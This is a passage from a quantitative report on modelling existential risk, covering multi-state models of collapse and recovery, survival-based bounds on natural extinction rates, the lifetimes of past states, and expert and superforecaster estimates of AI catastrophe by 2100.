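The direct route adds 0.02 to the denominator, and the route through collapse adds about 0.017. Collapse therefore accounts for 45 percent of all permanent losses, even though most collapses end in recovery.

### How permanent an absorbing state has to be

Marking a state as absorbing sets the chance of leaving it to exactly zero, which is a strong claim about a government. Suppose that permanent loss in the example is always a worthless tyranny, but that people have a 1 in 1,000 chance each century of overthrowing it and returning to the present state. The tyranny then lasts 100,000 years on average. But if the future lasts a million years, humanity almost always reaches security eventually, and a world that has just fallen under the tyranny is still worth about 85 percent of V. If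 the chance of escape is 1 in 100,000 per century, that world is worth about 3 percent of V. A modeller can treat a state as absorbing if the average stay in it would be many times longer than τ.

No past regime comes close to that, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes technologies that could change this. If people stopped ageing, a leader could stay in office indefinitely. Advanced AI systems that enforced the laws could copy their goals without error, and people could reset any system whose goals had drifted.

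### When a collapse uses up the next chance

In the worked example, a civilisation that has recovered from five collapses has the same prospects as one that has never collapsed, because the rates depend only on the current state. A model with this property is called a Markov chain. The assumption fails if each civilisation uses up something that the next one needs.

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the central post in a series by the pseudonymous forum writer Arepo, uses a model that counts past catastrophes. "Industrial after one catastrophe" and "industrial after two" are separate states, each with its own transition rates. Rebuilding could get harder each time, since coal might be available to the first civilisation that rebuilds but not to later ones, and phosphorus reserves might run out by the second or third rebuilding. Some effects go the other way, since survivors could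 learn from old technology or become more careful with weapons.

To make the same change in the worked example, suppose that every collapse halves the chance per century of later reaching security, from 0.08 to 0.04, then 0.02 and so on. The chance of reaching security, starting from today, falls from 0.69 to 0.55. A first collapse reduces the future's expected value by 45 percent instead of 17 percent, because a civilisation that recovers has only a 36 percent chance of reaching security.

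How steeply the prospects fall also affects what people should do about collapse. If they fall steeply, civilisation has only a few attempts, and Arepo suggests that saving resources for later attempts might do more good than speeding up recovery. A nuclear war that destroys useful materials would then be worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If prospects hardly fall and civilisation has hundreds of attempts, mild but very long-lasting damage, such as toxic metals building up in ecosystems, could matter more because it lowers the chance of success on each attempt.

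A count of catastrophes still leaves out relevant history, such as how long each recovery took. A recovery that took 10,000 years could give the next industrial civilisation a better start than one that took 500, because forests would have regrown and much of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere.

### Estimates from the forum series

Arepo's original model has seven states: extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial, industrial, the time of perils, multiplanetary and interstellar. In the time of perils, a civilisation has technology that could bring it down but does not yet have self-sustaining settlements on more than one planet. The model treats an interstellar civilisation as secure. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) removes the survival state, on the view that humanity would almost certainly get through it. It also separates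 today's time of perils from later ones, when little or no fossil fuel would be left.

The most detailed version divides the time of perils into years of progress to include smaller setbacks. If the risk of a major catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year, a depression that sets progress back ten years lowers the chance of getting through the period without a major catastrophe by about 2 percent. If such a catastrophe would cut humanity's prospects by 20 percent, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4 percent. Extinction would be a far greater loss, but depressions are much more common.

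A later post, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, provides a simple and a full calculator for these models. Both calculate the chance of becoming interstellar from the rates a user enters. Three of the four estimates below are Arepo's, and the other is by David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after a global disaster.

| Estimate | Chance from today | Chance from a preindustrial state | Cost of falling to preindustrial, as a share of the cost of extinction | Cost of falling to industrial |
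|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator | 0.52 | 0.23 | 56% | 48% |
| Full, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 44% | 35% |
| Full, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 17% | 2% |
| Full, Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% | 9% |

Arepo's view is closer to the pessimistic estimate. The more pessimistic we are about recovery, or about later times of perils, the worse a setback looks relative to extinction, because a civilisation that will probably never recover its prospects has already lost most of what it would lose by going extinct.

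Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses, and the full calculator needs about 65 of them, so the results are useful mainly for showing what a person's guesses imply. The calculators have no separate state for the arrival of advanced AI. Arepo expects that arrival to lead quickly to extinction, to security or to neither, and so to fit badly into a model of continuing risk. The calculators also assign the same value to every interstellar future and approximately no value to anything else, so a permanent dystopia on Earth counts about the same as extinction.

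### Ten futures over 1,000 years

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) estimates how much of the time civilisation would be functioning, rather than where it ends up. It simulates ten futures over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times. The futures are detailed scenarios that Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* to guide the search for signs of technology on other planets.

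In the simulation, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random hazard strikes. It lies dormant for some decades, then recovers a fraction of the original stock and starts again. In the future called Living with the Land, civilisation has 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is then dormant for 100 years, recovers 60 units, uses them up in 24 years, and repeats this cycle. Over the full 1,000 years, it is active about 38 percent of the time.

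| Future | Description | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | Abundant resources, no hazard | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | Post-biological, small hazard | None in about two thirds of runs | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive technological expansion | 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | Repeated collapse and regrowth | 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 7.5 | 57% |
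| Living with the Land | Low-impact, with scarce resources | 6.6 | 38% |

The other three futures also collapse in every run. One of them, an authoritarian state short of resources, collapses nearly ten times on average.

Blanco and colleagues varied the inputs one at a time. How fast civilisation uses resources and what fraction it gets back after a collapse usually mattered most, except in a high-technology future with a hazard of 0.005 a year, where the hazard mattered most. They suggest that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing existential hazards.

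That comparison is weak evidence about existential risk, because the model has no absorbing state. Even an "existential hazard" causes only a collapse, and recovery always follows. Technology affects nothing else in the equations, so the results barely change whether a collapse destroys 10 percent of it or 80 percent. Each recovery restores the same fraction of the original stock, so the tenth collapse leaves civilisation no worse off than the second.

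The growth rates come from the earlier scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues. Blanco and colleagues chose the other inputs to fit each story, and they describe the values for collapse and recovery as "not based on empirical observation". Golden Age never collapses because they set both its resource use and its hazard to zero. Two of the earlier scenarios collapsed into a stable state and one oscillated, but in the simulation seven of the ten collapse in every run. The 200 runs capture little of the uncertainty about the inputs, because they vary resource use by only about 5 percent and don't vary the hazard.

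According to Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design". But they gave half of the futures a hazard of zero, so luck could have little effect on the results.

### Futures that survive but fall far short

So far, this report has treated all futures with lasting security as equally valuable. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that most of the difference in value between possible futures may lie among these secure ones. The essays separate Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. They measure value against the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of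 how well things could go.

Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives would be worth 10 percent as much as the best feasible one. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his views. Eliminating the risk to survival would gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 72 percent. This is 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

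Ord's reply that a remaining tenth of value hardly affects the total doesn't apply here, because it concerns what is left after a catastrophe, whereas in this case survival itself is worth only a tenth. Under the definition used here, a process that permanently locked in such a future would be an existential catastrophe, but MacAskill reserves the term for a near-total loss.

In a multi-state model, this means splitting the secure state in two. In the worked example, the chance of reaching security is 0.08 per century. Suppose 0.02 of that leads to a future worth V and 0.06 to one permanently stuck at 0.1V. The present state is then worth about 0.22V. Moving 0.01 of the chance per century from the poor future to the good one adds 0.077V. Halving the direct risk of permanent loss, which also changes a rate by 0.01, adds only 0.021V. In the original example, where all secure futures are equally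 good, halving the direct risk adds 0.064V, and moving chance from one secure future to another adds nothing.

The calculation does not account for which rate is easier to change. MacAskill calls this the strongest objection to the argument and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. Work on Flourishing has lasting value only if the better future persists. According to one of the essays, persistence is likely soon because people will gain more control over the future and face fewer disruptions. If so, bad institutions and values could persist too.

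MacAskill also notes, following Trammell, that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably more vulnerable or less well coordinated than average. Its future may therefore be worth less than that of a world that survives easily. A modeller can include this by giving the two kinds of world separate states, as Arepo does for civilisations that have collapsed before.

### Loss without a single decisive event

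In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a very powerful system causes an abrupt disaster. This is the usual picture, and it fits Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the accumulative version, smaller harms weaken society over time until an event that a healthier society would have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights worsen one another.

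The accumulative version needs at least one state between robust and lost. Suppose a robust society has a 20 percent chance per century of becoming fragile, and a fragile one has a 30 percent chance per century of being lost. Among societies that have survived so far, the risk of loss is zero in the first century, 6 percent in the second, about 10 percent in the third and 15 percent in the sixth. The risk rises although neither rate changes, because a growing share of the surviving societies is fragile. A modeller who looked only for catastrophes would see none in the first century and might conclude that the risk was low.

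Becoming fragile cuts a society's expected remaining time from 8.3 centuries to 3.3, so most of the damage can happen before anything people would call a catastrophe. But if a fragile society has a 30 percent chance per century of becoming robust again, a society that starts out robust can expect to last 13.3 centuries instead of 8.3. All these rates are invented, and Kasirzadeh doesn't supply real ones. The paper's diagram of the two paths has no units of time, and the paper leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work.

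Even the accumulative version has a final triggering event, but Assadi considers losses that have none. In an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of agriculture may be an example. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win conflicts over territory. In future, digital minds might compete for work by copying and modifying themselves until they valued nothing but work. If competition permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential in this way, it would be an existential catastrophe with no clear date.

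A modeller can represent this by letting v(t) decline within a state. The expected value of the future is the integral of S(t)v(t), so a steady decline in value reduces it by exactly as much as a constant hazard of the same size. If humanity never goes extinct but each century is worth 1 percent less than the one before, the whole future is worth about 100 centuries like the first. A future of constant value with a 1 percent risk of extinction per century is worth about the same. An estimate of extinction risk alone would be zero for the first future.

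Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or military technology that favours defence so strongly that communities can ignore competition. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, it is at least as probable as their joint absence. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones are absent, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 1 in 8 or more. Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be bad. Preventing it could also create other risks. A world government strong enough to stop competition might become a lasting tyranny, which would only move probability from one bad outcome to another.

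### Whether the extra states are worth adding

Every new state adds transition rates to estimate. The worked example has two states that civilisation can leave, with up to three ways out of each, so it needs at most six rates. Arepo's revised model has seven states, five of which civilisation can leave. Civilisation never returns to today's time of perils, so the model needs at most 26 rates. Evidence for most of them is very scarce. As Bostrom notes, every collapse in history has been local, and other societies survived, so nobody has observed recovery from a global one.

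A single guessed rate can make a large difference. If the chance of permanent loss from collapse is 0.02 per century instead of 0.10, the chance of reaching security rises from 0.69 to 0.77. If it is 0.50, the chance of reaching security falls to 0.53. A model with many such inputs can produce almost any answer, and its detail can make that answer look better supported than it is.

Arepo replies that leaving a state out of the model doesn't avoid guessing about it. A funder who spends only on preventing extinction, for the sake of the long-term future, already assumes that smaller catastrophes do too little lasting damage, or cost too much to prevent, to be worth the money. This is a good argument for including a state when someone has to choose between the two kinds of project, but a weaker one when the state doesn't affect any decision.

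Two outcomes are enough if the modeller wants only the chance of each final outcome and can estimate the total rate of permanent loss by all routes. In the worked example, that rate is 0.037, with 0.02 from direct loss and 0.017 from loss through collapse. A model with this loss rate, a security rate of 0.08 and no collapse state gives the same 0.69 chance of reaching security. It also gives nearly the same value for the future if little of that value comes from the centuries before the final outcome.

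If the total rate is unknown, the modeller can run the two-outcome model twice, once treating collapse as the end and once assuming no collapse. The results in the example are 0.40 and 0.80, and the true figure lies between them unless collapse improves humanity's prospects. If both results lead to the same decision, the modeller doesn't need to estimate the chance of recovery.

A model that treats collapse as being as bad as extinction and a model that treats it as harmless will lead to different decisions about which to prevent. With the rates in the worked example, preventing one permanent loss is worth as much as preventing six collapses. If each collapse halves the later chance of reaching security, preventing one permanent loss is worth only slightly more than preventing two collapses.

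## Fitting the model to evidence

The worked example of collapse and recovery used invented rates. A modeller can replace some of them with estimates based on humanity's survival so far, the lifetimes of past states, and forecasts. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, finds no single best method. The methods are hard to rank partly because they provide evidence about different parts of the hazard curve.

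| Evidence | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival so far | An upper limit on the natural hazard | Risk from new technology, and collapse without extinction |
| Lifetimes of past states | Whether the risk of collapse changes with age | The level of risk for humanity as a whole |
| A forecast for one date | The cumulative hazard up to that date | When the risk falls before that date, and all later risk |
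| Forecasts for several dates | The rough shape of the curve up to the last date | All later risk |

### How survival limits the natural hazard

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be without making humanity's survival very surprising. Natural risks include asteroids, supervolcanoes and anything else that already threatened our ancestors, including dangers nobody has identified. If the rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). Survival is almost certain if μ is near zero, but its chance falls to 10 percent if μ is 2.30/t, because ln 10 is about 2.30, and to one in a million if μ is 13.8/t.

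| Start of the record | Length (years) | Annual rate that gives survival a 10 percent chance | Annual rate that gives it one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

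The bound of 1 in 870,000 comes from the longest record and the weaker standard of proof. The shortest record and the stricter standard give a bound about 60 times higher. The probability that the true rate exceeds a bound depends on what the modeller believed beforehand, so it is not the same as either standard. For the two-million-year record, someone who thought all rates equally likely should give a 10 percent chance that the rate is above 1 in 870,000. Someone who thought each order of magnitude from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ equally likely should give about 1 percent.

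Other evidence supports the stricter standard more clearly than the figure of 1 in 870,000. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above 1 in 870,000 but far below 1 in 14,000. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions happen about once in 30 million. By one estimate, large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but they probably don't threaten extinction. Most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

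If the hazard varied over time, the same calculation limits its average over the period.

### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

A well-known objection to this method is that if humans needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find a record of human survival at least that long, however high the extinction rate was.

To measure the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step, such as the origin of language or writing, that humans must take before anyone can study the record. They then consider only the histories in which this step comes before extinction. In their simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening every year. The bias is greatest when that chance is close to zero, and the likelihood of the rate μ is then

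(1 + μt) exp(−μt)

The 10 percent bound rises from 2.30/t to 3.89/t, less than a factor of two. For the two-million-year record, it rises from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 510,000.

The bias is small because a high extinction rate leaves populations little time to develop science. Suppose that extinction takes 1,000 years on average and developing science takes a million. Very few populations would develop science, but those that did would take only about 1,000 years, since the slower ones would already be extinct. Their scientists would find a short record, so a long record is still evidence of a low extinction rate.

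The bias becomes serious if science could not have come early. If the step always takes exactly τ years, the likelihood is exp(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after the step are evidence. With a record of 200,000 years and τ of 195,000 years, the 10 percent bound weakens to about 1 in 2,200 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that science needs a fixed time to develop. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who attributes our survival to such luck must hold that an early start to science was even less likely. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the pace of development varied a lot. This is weaker evidence about science, which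 arrived late everywhere. The extinction rates of other mammals are more useful evidence, because our ability to study them hardly depends on whether they survived.

### Why the bound doesn't cover new technology

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. With a short record, the same method can rule out little. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 81 years, so the 10 percent bound on extinction from them is 2.30/81, or 2.8 percent a year. At that rate, the risk over a century would be 94 percent. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a forum essay, similarly argues about AI that a history without catastrophe leaves a very wide range of possible risks, and that any single estimate within that range comes from the prior.

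Technology can also make natural dangers worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 under their loosest bound on that risk, or 870 under their tightest. Human activity would then account for nearly all of the risk. They also consider the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, that year's extinction risk was more than four times their loosest bound.

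A modeller can cap the natural part of the hazard at about 0.01 percent per century and add everything else separately. This bound does not limit the risk of collapse, because for most of the two million years it is based on there was no civilisation to collapse.

*Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting collapse, explains how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated humanity's remaining lifespan from its age alone. He assumed that we observe humanity at a random point in its lifespan. There is then a 95 percent chance that we are in the middle 95 percent of that lifespan, in which case a species 200,000 years old will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The chance of lasting at least x more years is t/(t + x), where t is the species' age, so the risk of extinction over the next 1,000 years is 0.5 percent. But the argument assumes that we have no reason to think the present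 is unusual, and people who believe we live in a time of perils would reject that assumption.

### What the lifetimes of past states show

Humanity has never gone extinct, but hundreds of states have ended, and their lifetimes might show whether risk changes with age. Samuel Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires over three millennia. Nithin Sivadas explains in an online manuscript that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard, so an old empire was no more likely to fall in the next year than a young one. Sandberg later found the same pattern in other datasets.

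Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) analysed two databases of premodern states, Seshat and Moros, and reached a different conclusion. Few of these states ended early, and the most common lifetime was about 200 years. In the best-fitting model, the risk of collapse rises for the first 200 years and then levels off.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests that many short-lived states are missing from the databases. They may have left few traces, or historians may have classed them as uprisings. The Seshat database mostly samples once per century, so it can easily miss a state that lasted a few decades.

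In Wand's model, every state faces the same constant risk, but a state that lasted t years has only a 1 − exp(−λt) chance of being in the database. Suppose the true risk is 0.35 percent a year and λ is 0.0035. The database then includes 16 percent of the states that lasted 50 years and 83 percent of those that lasted 500. Although the true risk is constant, the risk among recorded states appears to rise with age, from 0.10 percent a year at age 50 to 0.23 percent at age 200 and 0.32 percent at age 500.

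Wand finds that this model fits the Moros data about as well as rising risk does, and the Seshat data only slightly worse. We therefore can't tell from lifetimes alone whether states age. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports a third pattern among civilisations that existed between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, in which most survive to a late age and then end within a fairly short span, as people do. Empires, states and civilisations have different start and end dates, so these findings may not conflict.

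None of them applies well to humanity as a whole. When a state falls, most of its people usually survive under another one, so the hazard for states is far too high to use for human extinction. It is also unclear how old global civilisation is. It might be about 250 years old, counting from industrialisation, or 5,000, counting from the first states. Both ages are past the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found, so their model and Arbesman's would both predict a constant risk from now on.

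The biggest gap in the evidence is how often states fall together. At a risk of 0.35 percent a year, a state has a 30 percent chance of ending within a century. If 41 such states were independent, the chance of all of them ending in the same century would be about 2 in 10²². The real chance of a global collapse must be much higher, because modern states share trade, technology and enemies, but the lifetimes of separate states aren't enough to estimate how much higher.

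Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, extrapolates from more than 400 past societies to the whole world. In *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario*, Tangermann quotes him as saying that "self-termination is most likely", but that nobody can put a date on it. A hazard curve requires dates, so the historical data are more useful in a multi-state model, as a rough guide to how often regional collapses begin.

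### What forecasters expect this century

For risks without a historical record, the main evidence is expert judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 percent.

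These forecasts are now out of date because AI has advanced much faster than the participants expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the first 38 questions to resolve, reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so it doesn't show which group to trust about 2100.

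*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's survey of May and June 2026, which covered two scenarios for AI in 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

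Two other surveys used different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Survey | When | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Population falls below 5,000 by 2100 | Medians: experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
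| Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Medians: experts 20%, superforecasters 9% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction | 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance |
| Noetel | Late 2025 | A catastrophic outcome from AI within five years | Above 5% for each of the 24 risks |
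| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Expert medians: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The events differ enormously in size. On the severity scale that MIT FutureTech published for the survey of 24 risks, an outcome can count as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people. Killing 10 percent of humanity would mean about 800 times as many deaths. A modeller who mistook a 5 percent chance of catastrophe over five years for an existential hazard, and held it constant, would get a 64 percent existential risk per century. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk frameworks call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, but that standard applies to disasters in general.

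The probability of extinction is not a fixed fraction of the probability of catastrophe. In the 2022 medians that Rose Hadshar reports, AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe from AI. Superforecasters thought extinction was 1/54 as likely as catastrophe for nuclear weapons, and about 1/560 as likely for natural pathogens. Extinction is much harder to bring about because, as *Extinction of the human species* explains, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

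Collapse also needs a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an estimate of recovery after a collapse must state that it assumes the collapse has happened. In a multi-state model, that estimate applies to the transition out of collapse, so it would be wrong to use it as the chance of recovery measured from today.

The way a survey asks for a probability can affect the answer as much as the event itself does. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that machines would outperform humans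 at every task by certain years, and others for the year when the probability would reach certain levels. The answers put the 50 percent date 34 years away in one case and 17 in the other.

### One probability fits many curves

Suppose a modeller accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction by 2100, 74 years from now. The cumulative hazard over that period is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard over 1,000 years is 1000/74 times as large, or 1.42, which gives a 76 percent risk of extinction. If the hazard rises linearly from zero, the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time and reaches 19.2 over 1,000 years, which gives about a 4 in a billion chance of survival. If the hazard is constant until 2100 and then falls to the natural bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, the risk over 1,000 years is about 10 percent.

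| Hazard | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Risk from 2100 to 2200, given survival to 2100 | Risk within 1,000 years | Expected duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.4% | 10% | 13% | 76% | 700 |
| Constant, then the natural bound | 3.4% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% | 780,000 |
| Rising in a straight line from zero | 1.1% | 10% | 38% | Nearly 100% | 200 |

The expected durations differ by a factor of almost 4,000, although all three curves match the forecast for 2100 exactly. A forecast for 2050 would help identify the rising hazard, but it couldn't distinguish a constant hazard from one that falls in 2100.

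### What several dates can reveal

The 2022 tournament and the 2026 survey both included questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100. The average hazard between two dates is the increase in cumulative hazard divided by the number of years between them. The table gives these averages in chances per million per year. The natural bound is 1.15 in the same units.

| Median forecasts | Until 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
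|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction from any cause | 12 | 145 | 141 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction from AI | 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction from AI | 24 | 540 | 390 |
| Experts in 2026, AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | 180 | 460 | 200 |
| Experts in 2026, AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | 2,200 | 2,100 | 1,100 |

The superforecasters' hazard from AI keeps rising throughout the century, while the AI experts' hazard falls somewhat after 2050. In the rapid scenario of 2026, the hazard is high from the start and later halves. These curves are approximate, because the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100, so perhaps nobody holds exactly the view shown in any row.

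*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* similarly uses the tournament's forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate how much annual danger a time of perils adds. To estimate when that period might end, it assumes that the chance of it ending is the same every year.

Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the AI experts' were 6 and 7 percent. These medians imply that if humanity survives to 2100, the risk between 2100 and 2200 is about 2 percent according to the superforecasters and 1 percent according to the experts, reversing the order of the two groups' estimates for this century.

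Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in April and May 2023, when they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, starting before 2100 was 20 percent. The sceptics' median was 0.12 percent. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, however, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

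The two groups therefore disagree partly about timing, which estimates for 2100 alone would hide. But the wider set of outcomes also includes the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing, so the results don't show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader definition.

### How much the choice of model matters

Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) compares three hazard structures for estimating the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years: a time of perils, a multi-state model with competing risks, and a model in which the hazard depends on how capability and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez takes the natural background rate from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and updates the other inputs using the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

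The median estimates range from about 0.01 to about 0.49, equivalent to average hazards of 10 and 670 per million a year. This gap is larger than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of it to the choice of structure. Some of it may come from assuming that AI turns out well, since the lowest estimate is labelled "post-alignment". But structure alone can produce an even larger difference, as the three curves fitted to 10 percent by 2100 show.

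The tournament's questions were about extinction, but the models are about unrecoverable collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez connects the two with a parameter, κ, and finds that the forecasts hardly change its initial assumed value. More forecasts of the same kind wouldn't help estimate κ, because they contain no information about how often a collapse becomes permanent without extinction.

### Questions that would tell the curves apart

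The 2026 expert survey included a useful kind of question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050. Assuming such a disaster happens, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035.

Forecasters could answer the same question about extinction. If it happens within the next 1,000 years, by what year is there an even chance that it has already happened? In the three-curve example, the answer is about 2361 for the constant hazard, 2063 for the hazard that falls in 2100 and 2216 for the rising hazard. Other questions could test particular parts of a model:

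- If humanity survives to 2100 without an existential catastrophe, what is the chance of one by 2200? If it survives to 2200, what is the chance of one by 2300?
- What is the chance that the risk ever falls below 1 in 10,000 per century and stays there for 10,000 years? If it does, when will that period start?
- If a dangerous technology took twice as long to reach a stated level, with no extra safety work, how would the total risk change on the way there? A large increase would point to state risk.
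- If civilisation collapses worldwide but people survive, what is the chance that they regain industry within 500 years? What is the chance that they never do?

Forecasts for later centuries can be misleading when forecasters are unsure of the present risk. Survival is evidence of a low rate, so someone who believes in a constant but unknown hazard should give a lower risk for the next century, just as someone who expects a time of perils would. To distinguish the two views, researchers could ask forecasters what the risk from 2100 to 2200 would be if the risk between now and 2100 were known to be 10 percent. Those who believe in a constant hazard should answer 13 percent, and those who expect lasting safety should give a much lower figure.

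Each forecaster should answer the whole set, and the organisers should publish the individual answers. A modeller could then build a survival curve for each person and average the curves, which isn't possible with only a separate median for each date.

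## Valuing an action that changes risk over time

A fitted hazard curve doesn't yet tell a funder what a project is worth. For that, a modeller also needs the value of the future beyond each point on the curve. Suppose again that nothing of value follows a catastrophe, so the expected value of the future is the integral of S(u)v(u), where u is the date. An action now removes a small amount of cumulative hazard, ε, at time t. Survival before t stays the same. At every later date the cumulative hazard is lower by ε, which multiplies the probability of survival by exp(ε), or about 1 + ε. The action therefore gains

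ε × R(t), where R(t) = ∫ S(u)v(u) du from t onward

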